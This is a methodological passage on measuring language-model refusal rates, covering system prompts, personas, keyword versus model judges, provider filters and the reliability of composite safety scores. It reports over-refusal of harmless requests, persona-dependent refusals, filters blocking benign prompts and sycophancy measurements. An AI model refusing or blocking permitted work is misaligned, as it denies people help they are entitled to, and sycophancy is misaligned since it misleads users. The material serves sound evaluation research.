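The safety prompt lowered compliance by 7 to 16 points in every model, which is close to a main effect. Leaving out the template's markers had little effect on the Llama 3 models but tripled Llama 2 7B's compliance. With the proper template, Llama 2 7B looks safer than Llama 3 8B, but without the markers it complies twice as often as Llama 3 8B. This is an interaction between model and template, so the ranking of the two models depends on the template.

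Some of the safety prompt's effect is intended rather than error, since a developer who asks for caution presumably wants more borderline requests refused. But *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that changing only the system prompt substantially raised or lowered refusals on three sets of harmless requests, and that prompts stressing safety made over-refusal worse.

The effect of the helpfulness prompt is harder to justify, and it complicates the main *SORRY-Bench* ranking of 56 models. Most of the models ran without a system prompt, but the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen models had "You are a helpful assistant", and Vicuna had a longer one. In the table above, a similar prompt lowered compliance by 1 to 11 points. Small gaps in the ranking could therefore come from the system prompts instead of the models.

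### Personas and answer formats

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues combined the nine prompt versions described earlier with 15 personas covering gender, race, religion and disability, which made 135 possible templates. Each prompt asked how a particular kind of person would answer one of three questions: whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. The researchers drew ten templates at random for each text, which gave 127,010 prompts per model. They ran the prompts at temperature 0 and identified refusals with a keyword rule.

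On average, the models refused 1.4% of the sentence-logic prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts. Some refused almost only when given a persona. Qwen 1.5 32B, for example, refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and none without one. A model may have good reason not to speak for a whole group, so this gap isn't necessarily an error. The difference between personas is harder to defend. Averaged over models, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The earlier Llama models refused most often for Black and White personas, while Qwen 1.5 32B did so for transgender and non-binary ones.

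The three answer formats were an open question, an instruction to give only the label, and an instruction to give only the label and pick one of the options. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models refuse more when the prompt doesn't force an answer. For offensiveness, that holds for Llama 3 8B, which refused 55% of open questions and about 8% of the stricter prompts, and for Gemma 2 9B, which refused 40% of open questions and almost none of the stricter prompts. Llama 2 7B and 13B refused the stricter prompts more often than the open questions. The 7B version refused 61% of open questions and about 84% of the stricter prompts.

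The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a refusal by adding one coefficient each for the persona, task, prompt version and model. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The coefficient for the offensiveness task was 4.16, so the odds of a refusal were about 64 times those for the sentence logic task. The odds were 14 times as high for a Black persona as for an atheist one.

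The six stricter prompt versions had odds 4 to 7 times lower than the first open version. But the second open version, which differed from the first only in phrasing, also had odds about 5 times lower. The paper describes the effect of prompts as relatively weak, which is true compared with the effects of model and task, but a fivefold difference between two paraphrases is large for anyone who tests only one phrasing.

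This regression estimates only main effects, so each prompt version gets one coefficient for all models, which averages Llama 2's increase under strict formats with the other models' decreases. The largest coefficients are also misleading. Qwen 2.5 32B never refused, so its log-odds have no finite value, and the reported −19.34 is an artifact of the fitting method.

### A sensitivity index and a variance component

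Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ranked the four factors with a global sensitivity index, which measures how much the distribution of scores changes once the level of a factor is known. The index uses the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. For 0/1 scores it simplifies. If p is the overall refusal rate and p(x) is the rate at level x of a factor, then

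index = average of |p(x) − p| / [2p(1 − p)]

The share of variance that a main effect explains has a similar form:

share = average of (p(x) − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

The index and the variance measure are both 0 if the factor makes no difference to the refusal rate and 1 if it determines every refusal. Between these extremes, the index is larger because it uses absolute differences, while the variance measure uses squared ones. The published refusal rates allow a comparison of the two for this study.

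| Factor | Sensitivity index | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.68 | 30% |
| Task | 0.34 | 4% |

The order is the same on both scales, but the model matters twice as much as the task on one and more than seven times as much on the other. Reading an index of 0.34 as "a third of the variance" would be a serious mistake.

The index also can't replace a variance component in a D study, because averaging over n templates divides the template component by n, and no such rule exists for the index. It also misses interactions when it is calculated for one factor at a time. In the second two-by-two table, the index for the template is zero because both templates have a refusal rate of 60%. The template's own variance component would be zero too, but a G study also estimates the interaction. The persona data could support such a study, since every text appeared in ten random combinations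 of persona and prompt version.

An advantage of the index for graded scores is that it can detect a template that makes scores more extreme without changing their mean. With 0/1 scores, no template can do this, because the refusal rate determines the whole distribution.

### Fixed and random templates

When a bank tests its own chatbot, the template is a fixed factor. If the bank's system prompt makes the model refuse a certain request, that refusal is a real property of the product. Another developer's prompt may not have the same effect, so the template is a random factor for someone evaluating a model released for any use.

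Suppose the variance components are 0.08 for requests, 0.01 for templates, 0.05 for their interaction and 0.06 for run-to-run noise, and the evaluator runs each request five times through one template.

| Template | Signal | Error | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.08 + 0.05 | 0.06/5 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.06/5 | 0.53 |

Both rows use the same answers, but the interaction counts as signal for the bank and as error for the general evaluator. The general evaluator could raise Φ to 0.77 by running each request once through five different templates, but could not calculate the 0.53 from a single template because of Brennan's "problem of one".

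Editing a prompt template can change how often a model refuses. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models refuse questions outside a product's subject, and lengthened the system prompt from one paragraph to eight. Accuracy on the product's own subject hardly changed, but refusals of off-topic questions varied much more. For one harder kind of off-topic question, Qwen 3 30B's refusal rate rose from 2.5% to 23.5%. A company that extends its system prompt should repeat the refusal test, even if the product's ordinary answers look the same.

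Weidener and colleagues put 36 of their biology prompts to five general-purpose models under four alternative system prompts, which gives an idea of how large the template component can be. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, which fits the earlier explanation that a filter outside the model makes most of their refusal decisions. The other three models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. With four values, a range of 26.7 points implies a standard deviation of at least 11 points, so for these three models, a refusal rate measured under one such prompt has at least that much uncertainty.

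The ranking of the providers stayed the same under all four system prompts. For the main benchmark, though, Weidener and colleagues had chosen to use a system prompt, partly because models differed more on harmless requests in pilot runs without one. That choice makes it easier to compare levels of biological risk, which was their aim, but it leaves out the condition that matters most to someone choosing a model to use without a system prompt.

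The evaluator also has to decide which templates to test. Users of a hosted chatbot can't remove the turn markers, so Llama 2 7B's 44% compliance without them would be irrelevant there. Anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, by accident or on purpose, so an evaluation of the open weights should include that case.

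## Who decides that an answer is a refusal

After the model has written its answers, a judge has to label each one 0 or 1. The cheapest judge is a keyword rule, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". It is consistent, unlike the model judge in Larsen's study, but it often gives the wrong label.

Jordan compared a keyword rule, which looked for standard refusal openings, with model judges on the 7,664 benchmark prompts he used for screening. For the judged rate, he again counted only refusals on which both judges agreed.

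| Model | Refusal rate by keyword | Refusal rate by judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers the question, while Opus 5 refuses in conversational language that the keyword rule doesn't recognise. The gap between their refusal rates is therefore 26 points when measured by keywords and 9 when measured by judges. No single correction could fix both rates, because the rule overcounts refusals for GPT-5 mini and undercounts them for Opus 5. Anonto and colleagues and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues both used keyword rules to compare models, so some of the differences they found may come from how each model phrases its answers.

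Keyword rules can also miss a large share of refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about biological risk, reports that keyword matching missed 41 of 94 refusals. Of the answers that keyword matching flagged, 93.0% were refusals. Together these figures imply that it flagged 57 answers, 53 of them correctly, so a keyword count would have reported 57 refusals instead of 94.

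*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better result for phrase matching, which agreed with human labels on 90.0% of answers to XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildGuard, a model trained to classify such answers, agreed on 96.3%. Phrase matching can evidently do well when the tested models use the phrases on its list, but an evaluator can't know whether they do without reading some answers.

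### What counts as declining

A model judge reads the answer and applies a written definition, called a rubric. The hard cases are answers in which the model announces a refusal and then provides the material, or does the reverse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that models often do this. The paper therefore labels each answer as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance according to what the model delivered, not what it said it was doing.

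Jordan's rubric also labels answers by the content they deliver, and it adds a fourth label for answers that only ask the user a question. A model that gives marketing tips when asked for a fake review has refused, because it did a different task. If someone asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer and the model replies that none does, the answer counts as compliance, because the user got the correct information. The same correction would count as a refusal if the user had asked for an article promoting the cure, because the model didn't produce the article.

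Another evaluator could reasonably define refusal differently. Xie and colleagues' judge, for example, labels nonsense as a refusal. Judges that follow different rubrics partly measure different things, so treating all of their disagreement as error would be misleading. The evaluator should choose one rubric, keep it fixed, and count only different readings of that rubric as error.

People don't always agree about refusals either. Three people labelled the XSTest answers for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, and each pair agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of them. WildGuard's 96.3% leaves out the answers they disagreed on, which were presumably the hardest, so it probably overstates the classifier's accuracy. Two of Li and colleagues' coders agreed perfectly on 100 answers, but only after three rounds of practice in which they discussed disagreements and revised the definitions.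 GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 95 of the 100 when given a version of the same definitions and 25 worked examples.

That 95% is less impressive than it looks, because 77 of the answers were non-compliance, and a judge that always gave that label would have scored 77%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

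For GPT-5.5, kappa was 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In one set of 36 conversations with GPT-5.6 sol, Jordan's two judges agreed 86.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.21. The judges gave nearly all the answers the same label, so chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement.

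The rule for handling disputed labels can matter as much as the choice of judge. Jordan's figure for GPT-5.6 sol's mixed results is 1.9%, but other defensible rules give figures from 1.1% to 29.1%. The most permissive rule puts all six of his models between 21.8% and 34.5%, so GPT-5.6 sol's apparent steadiness may have come from the rule. Jordan advises against ranking the models on this measure.

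### Input filter, model, output filter

In a commercial service, a refusal can come from three places. The provider may run an input filter, a separate classifier that can stop a request before or while the model writes its answer. If the request gets through, the model itself may decline. If the model does answer, an output filter may withhold the finished answer. In all three cases the user doesn't get what they asked for, and a benchmark may record a refusal.

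Jordan separated the layers using information that providers return with each answer, such as error codes and the reason the text stopped. The input filter blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts sent to Opus 5, and 517 of those came from collections labelled harmless. The model refused another 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the refusals came from the filter.

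Among the other models, GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none at the input stage. Output filters acted only four times across all six models.

Jordan's counts give several possible refusal rates for Opus 5 on the same prompts.

| What counts as a refusal | Rate for Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| A standard refusal opening in the model's text | 7.0% |
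| A refusal written by the model, out of all prompts | 10.3% |
| A refusal written by the model, out of prompts that passed the filter | 11.5% |
| A filter block or a refusal written by the model, out of all prompts | 20.7% |

GPT-5 mini's judged rate was 20.9%, with no filter involved. A customer would therefore find the two products about equally restrictive, although Opus 5 itself wrote only about half as many refusals. Someone choosing a product should count both the filter's blocks and the model's refusals, while a researcher studying how training affects refusals should count only the model's. But the filter probably blocks many requests that the model would have refused anyway, in which case Opus 5's refusal rate without the filter would be higher than 11.5%.

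Another reason to record the layers separately is that filter blocks probably vary less between runs than written refusals do, as Weidener and colleagues' results suggested. If one score combines the two, its run-to-run variance describes a mixture of both and would change whenever the provider adjusted the filter.

A scoring program that looks only at text can record a blocked request as compliance. This happens if the block comes back as an empty answer and a keyword rule finds no refusal phrase in it. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the service's error messages, which showed that filters had blocked 2% of their requests. Filters can also block judges, since they have to read the harmful material. Jordan found that Gemini's safety filter sometimes returned an empty string instead of a verdict. He retried with shorter excerpts and recorded the verdict as missing if every attempt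 failed.

### The judge as a facet

Judges can differ in overall strictness, which is a main effect, or disagree about particular answers, which is an interaction.

Asking the same judge twice measures neither effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice with identical results, giving a reliability coefficient of 1.000. The keyword rule that missed 41 of 94 refusals would also get 1.000. The paper suggests rewording the judge's instruction instead. In its simulation, a judge that was perfectly repeatable under any one phrasing had an average Φ of 0.865 when the phrasing varied.

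In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing varied both the judge and its instruction. The paper calls its approach total evaluation error. He used 141 items in 12 hazard categories from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by MLCommons, an industry group he is affiliated with. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged every item eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 labels and cost about $12.

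The judges labelled answers as safe or unsafe, which is not quite the same as labelling them as refusals or non-refusals. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and all three judges agreed on most items. According to Messing, the disagreements were about whether a refusal was adequate.

He analysed the labels with a mixed model:

label = mean + item + prompt + temperature + judge + two-way interactions + residual

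A mixed model estimates a value for each level of a fixed effect and a variance for each random effect. Messing treats temperature and judge as fixed because an evaluator chooses them deliberately, and treats items, prompts and the interactions as random, but Song and colleagues treat their language-model raters as random. Treating judges as random seems better for most refusal studies, because readers want to know how the tested model behaves and would accept any competent judge.

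Depending on the version, Messing's paper reports shares of either the variance of a single label or the variance of the mean score for the whole benchmark. Entries marked "about" are estimates derived from the published shares.

| Source | Share of variance in one label | Share of variance in the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | about 1% | 43.8% |
| Item | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44.2% | 16.7% |
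| Prompt-by-judge interaction | about 1% | 12.4% |
| Residual | 28.5% | about 0.3% |

The columns differ because averaging reduces some sources of variance more than others. Judges' disagreement about particular items is the largest source of variance in a single label. In the mean score, that disagreement averages out over 141 items and three judges, so its variance is divided by 423. A judge's overall strictness, like a style shared by all requests, shifts every item together, so its variance is divided only by three, the number of judges. Strictness therefore adds very little variance to one label but is the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark's result.

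These shares are specific to this benchmark and scale of measurement. When Messing analysed the log-odds of a safe label instead of the label itself, the item-by-judge interaction rose from 44% to 87% of the variance. In a separate check, it made up 60.6% of the variance for three newer judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 23.8% for the original panel. The newer judges may not have disagreed more often, because a share can also rise when other sources of variance shrink.

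### Why the prompt component is small

Prompt wording accounts for less than 5% of the variance in a single label, and Messing concludes that prompt engineering is not the bottleneck. Readers could easily misread this as showing that wording hardly matters in a safety evaluation.

Each item in Messing's study is a request paired with an answer the tested model had already written, so nothing in the experiment could change the answer. "Prompt" means the instruction given to the judge, and "temperature" means the judge's temperature. The small prompt component therefore shows that these judges gave similar labels when Messing reworded their instructions, but it doesn't measure how the tested model would respond to a reworded request. When Ibrahim and Zaki changed how a user asked about nursing homes, refusals ranged from none to more than 80%, an effect that a study of stored answers would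 miss.

The item component in Messing's data still includes the effects of the user's wording and the tested model's seed. With one answer per request, the analysis can't separate a request that always draws unsafe answers from one that happened to draw an unsafe answer that time, which is Brennan's "problem of one" again. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to generate several answers to each request and have several judges label each answer.

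Even for the judge's instruction, the estimate is probably too low. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants as close paraphrases, and Messing notes that people writing their own instructions might produce more varied ones.

### What three judges buy

Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the mean score by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, costs 120 times as much as the simplest one and cuts the standard error by only about three more percentage points.

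The published shares can be used to separate the prompts' contribution from the judges'. The second and third rows below are estimates from the same kind of formula, with the judge treated as random. The formula also reproduces Messing's own figures in the last two rows.

| Judge prompts | Judges | Repeats | Relative cost | Cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 19% |
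| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 49% |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 120 | 52% |

For the same money, two extra judges reduce the error twice as much as two extra prompts. Repeats barely reduce it, because the residual is already negligible in the mean score. The exact percentages are uncertain, since three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary in general. The costs cover only labelling, so the best way to divide the budget may be different for an evaluator who also has to pay to generate new answers.

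### Averaging shared mistakes

All these calculations measure how far a score is likely to fall from the average verdict of similar judges. If the judges all misread the same kind of answer, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Messing acknowledges this, and averaging helped little in another of his experiments. Three model judges labelled 50 answers about political institutions, and he compared their labels with the majority vote of nine people. A single judge with a single prompt and temperature matched the majority vote 77.7% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this only to about 80%.

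Judges do tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on a classification task, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the formula used earlier for repeated requests gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges choosing the better of two answers were worth 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

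Repeated votes from one judge add even less information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes from the same Qwen3 judge had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, three votes carry about as much information as 1.03 independent votes.

None of these three papers tested refusal labels, which may be easier to get right. But Jordan's check against human labels suggests that judges share an error there too. He had one person label 100 answers, chosen mostly because they looked hard to judge. His two judges agreed on 89 of them, and the person agreed with them on 81 of those 89. In seven of the other eight, the judges labeled the answer a refusal or only partial help, while the person labeled it compliance. On harmful requests, such errors make a model look safer than it is, and adding a third judge with the same tendency would not correct them.

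Human labels can also correct a refusal rate if the evaluator uses them to estimate two quantities. Let h be the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. Then

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose an over-refusal test records a refusal rate of 10%, using a judge that correctly labels 95% of refusals (h) and mislabels 5% of other answers as refusals (f). The true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 5.6%. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time can therefore make a low refusal rate look nearly twice as high, because most of the answers it labels are not refusals.

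The human-labelled answers should be a random sample of the true refusals and of the other answers. Jordan's 100 answers are unsuitable because he deliberately included many difficult ones. Each tested model also needs its own sample, since a judge can be too strict with one model and too lenient with another, as the keyword rule was with GPT-5 mini and Opus 5. Even 100 labels per model may not be enough. If a person finds that the judge mislabelled five of 100 answers that are not refusals, the 95% interval for f runs from about 2% to 11%. At the upper end, every refusal in the 10% example could be a labelling error.

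## One safety score for a whole model

A company choosing between two models, or a regulator deciding whether to allow one, wants a score for the whole model. The model is then the object of measurement. The requests are a facet, and so is the benchmark if the score is meant to describe safety in general.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the most direct test of such a score. David Gringras preregistered the study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. He gave 2,617 test items to the February 2026 versions of six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. Each model answered every item once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

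A scaffold, the software around a model, often calls it several times to produce one answer. Gringras tested three common types.

- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad. It used a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs, so most runs were a single call with a different prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** the model writes a draft, a second copy of the model criticises it, and the first copy can revise it once.
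- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the item into sub-questions and answers each one without seeing the original. It then combines these answers, this time with the original item in view.

### Refusals under three scaffolds

One of the four benchmarks measures refusal, using 250 requests from XSTest and 250 from the hard part of OR-Bench. A model should refuse 125 of the 500 and answer the other 375, and its score is the share of correct decisions. Compared with direct calls, the average score fell by 5.2 percentage points under ReAct and 0.5 under the multi-agent scaffold, and rose by 6.7 under map-reduce. The ReAct and map-reduce changes are far too large to be due to chance.

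The score rose under map-reduce as over-refusal fell by 13.7 points, but the models also refused fewer harmful requests. The published averages imply that refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 7 points, and Llama 4's fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Since three-quarters of the requests are harmless, any scaffold that makes models refuse less overall tends to raise the score. If three-quarters had been harmful instead, the same behaviour would have lowered it.

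A configuration error may also have affected these results. Gringras planned to allow scaffolded answers up to 2,048 tokens but limited all answers to 1,024. On this benchmark, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged answers were at least 1,000 tokens long, so the judge probably read many unfinished answers.

### Three more benchmarks and two answer formats

The other benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, compared with direct calls.

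| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat pooled changes of less than 2 points as practically equivalent to none, and the changes under both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fell within that margin. Someone who read only the bottom row would miss the 5-point loss on refusals under ReAct. Averaging over models hides even larger changes. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy and Llama 4 gained 18.8, while the average hardly changed.

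Much of the map-reduce loss may come from the question format. When the model splits up a multiple-choice question, the sub-questions almost never include the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4.

He also asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The first three rows below give the share of safe or truthful answers, and the last two give accuracy on control questions.

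| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format can change which model ranks first. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 on sycophancy by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers. These differences reflect both format and scoring, because software recorded the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the written ones. None of the 220 questions tested refusal, so the experiment does not show how format affects refusals.

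### Rescoring the refusals with keywords

An earlier version of the study identified refusals with a keyword rule. Gringras later returned to the model judge he had preregistered, and the two methods agreed poorly on 11,622 answers (kappa = 0.35). He then compared five exploratory findings using both methods.

| Finding | Keyword rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
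| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate answers that leak information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Differences in where models refuse within a scaffold | Three distinct types | Distinct only for clear-cut requests |

Only the first finding remained almost unchanged. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. According to Gringras, the rule misclassifies the long reasoning that scaffolds produce as partial compliance. It made more errors on scaffolded answers, so its mistakes looked like effects of the scaffold.

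### The G study

Gringras treated models (m) as the objects of measurement, and scaffolds (s) and benchmarks (b) as random facets. He left out Gemini 3 Pro, because the service had answered its sycophancy questions with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. That left five models with 16 scores each, one for every combination of scaffold and benchmark. For a composite that averages the 16 scores, the generalizability coefficient, which he calls G, is

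G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/4 + σ²(mb)/4 + σ²(msb)/16]

The result was 0.251. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance, and the model component was 0.00069, or 6.9 in squared percentage points. These figures and a projection from his D study are enough to estimate the remaining components.

| Source | Variance component | Contribution to the composite's variance |
|---|---|---|
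| Model | 6.9 | 6.9 (signal) |
| Model by scaffold | about 4 | 4/4 = 1.0 (error) |
| Model by benchmark | about 69 | 69/4 = 17.3 (error) |
| Remainder | about 38 | 38/16 = 2.4 (error) |

The models' general safety levels have a standard deviation of only 2.6 points (the square root of 6.9), while a model's score on any one benchmark typically differs by about 8 points from what its general level would predict. Nearly all the error in the composite therefore comes from the choice of benchmarks. Testing more scaffolds, the subject of the study, would barely reduce it.

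The D study projects a coefficient of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, which is six times as many combinations. Given the variance components above, a design with eight scaffolds would need roughly 60 benchmarks to reach 0.80.

All of this assumes that the four benchmarks represent a larger set. If an evaluator cares only about these four, the benchmark facet is fixed and the 17.3 counts as signal. The coefficient is then (6.9 + 17.3)/27.6, or about 0.88. So the composite may describe quite well how the five models compare on this mixture but give little idea of how they would compare on four other safety benchmarks.

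Gringras concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether a model is deployed. He reports a coefficient for ranking models, but a deployment decision usually depends on a model's absolute score. For that kind of decision, if the benchmarks are treated as a random sample, differences in their difficulty also count as error. Average scores under direct calls ranged from 34% on sycophancy to 91% on bias, and including that spread lowers the coefficient to about 0.04, which makes his case stronger than he suggests.

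A small model component is a problem in Gringras's design because it means the score barely distinguishes the models, but it is not always a problem. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons, and treated the models and prompts as facets. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting how much the pupils learned, so switching models would not fix the ratings.

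### Why five models give such a wide interval

The coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Sixty thousand answers cannot narrow this interval much, because the spread between models is estimated from five composites, which leaves four degrees of freedom.

A standard calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from five models is. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated with four degrees of freedom has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. The composites have a variance of about 27.6, so the true variance could be anywhere from 10 to 228. About 20.7 of the 27.6 is error. At the lower end of the interval, nothing is left for real differences between models and the coefficient is 0. At the upper end, it is (228 − 20.7)/228, or 0.91. Gringras found almost the same range by drawing five models at random with replacement 10,000 times.

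One model, Opus 4.6, has a large influence on the result. It scored 80.5% over all benchmarks and scaffolds, while the other four models scored between 66.8% and 70.5%. Unlike the G study, these overall rates give more weight to benchmarks with more items, but they show that Opus accounts for about three-quarters of the squared spread. Each random draw of five models has a 33% chance of leaving Opus out, and the coefficient then probably falls to around zero. Gringras also used mainly Opus to build the evaluation software. He discusses this conflict at length and asks for an independent replication.

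His three sensitivity analyses show the same instability.

| Data | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.251 | 0 to 0.879 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0 to 0.87 |
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0 to 0.75 |
| All six models, with gaps in the data | 0.37 | 0 to 0.89 |

All four intervals overlap almost completely, so the 0.58 does not prove that sycophancy spoils an otherwise sound composite. The 0.00 comes from data that still included the answers from the wrong Gemini model.

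If the true coefficient were 0.25, an evaluator would need about 80 models before the interval excluded zero, even with the error variance known exactly. Smaller studies could use a check from *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which generated artificial data with a known answer and the same number of models as the real study, to see how well the design could separate the components. The paper reports no coefficient for models because it standardised the scores in a way that forced the model component to zero.

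Testing more models makes the coefficient more precise only if the models differ from one another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran a G study of general answer quality with 42 systems. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the coefficient with a single judge and unlimited questions was 0.60, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.72. This interval is much narrower than Gringras's, but it is probably too narrow, because the 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Adding old or weak models also widens the spread between systems, which makes any test look more reliable. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four question sets. There are not 80 independent frontier models to test, so a precise coefficient for that group may not be possible.

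Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

This formula does not use the spread between models. In Anand's data, the formula's result had an interval of about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the system variance was wider than the estimate itself. For Gringras's composite, which has an error variance of 20.7, the formula gives a threshold of about 13 points, so Opus's 10-point lead over GPT-5.2 would not count as a difference in general safety. If the four benchmarks are treated as fixed, the threshold falls to about 5 points. Opus then clearly leads the other four models on this mixture, but those four remain indistinguishable from one another.

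### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Scores are much more consistent across capability benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They divided the variance in scores by benchmark, architecture, contributor (who submitted the model) and type of tuning. The published shares add up to about 27% of the variance for differences between models that hold across benchmarks, and about 30% for differences specific to a benchmark, including noise. For an average over six benchmarks, these totals imply a coefficient of roughly 0.85.

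The figure is approximate because many combinations of the four factors are rare in the data. The leaderboard also contains models of very different sizes, which are easy to rank. The ranking was fragile at the top. After Hardy and colleagues controlled for these factors and estimated a general ability, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on safety benchmarks for AI agents and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22, so it does not infer a common safety factor. With 18 models, though, a single correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.62, and one of the study's patterns reversed when it excluded Meta's models.

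In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated an ability for each model on each of eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated.

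Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An average over all eight benchmarks combines these opposing scores, so its value depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes. The refusal benchmark in Gringras's study has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it combines harmful and harmless requests in one score.

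The correlation of 0.89 also suggests that refusal strictness alone can be a fairly reliable property of a model. If two benchmarks are interchangeable, the correlation between them estimates the generalizability coefficient for either one. A coefficient of 0.89 would be far above Gringras's 0.251, although the 134 models vary more than Gringras's five, and each gave only one answer per request. Gringras's coefficient combines bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, so it isn't evidence that refusal scores alone are unreliable.

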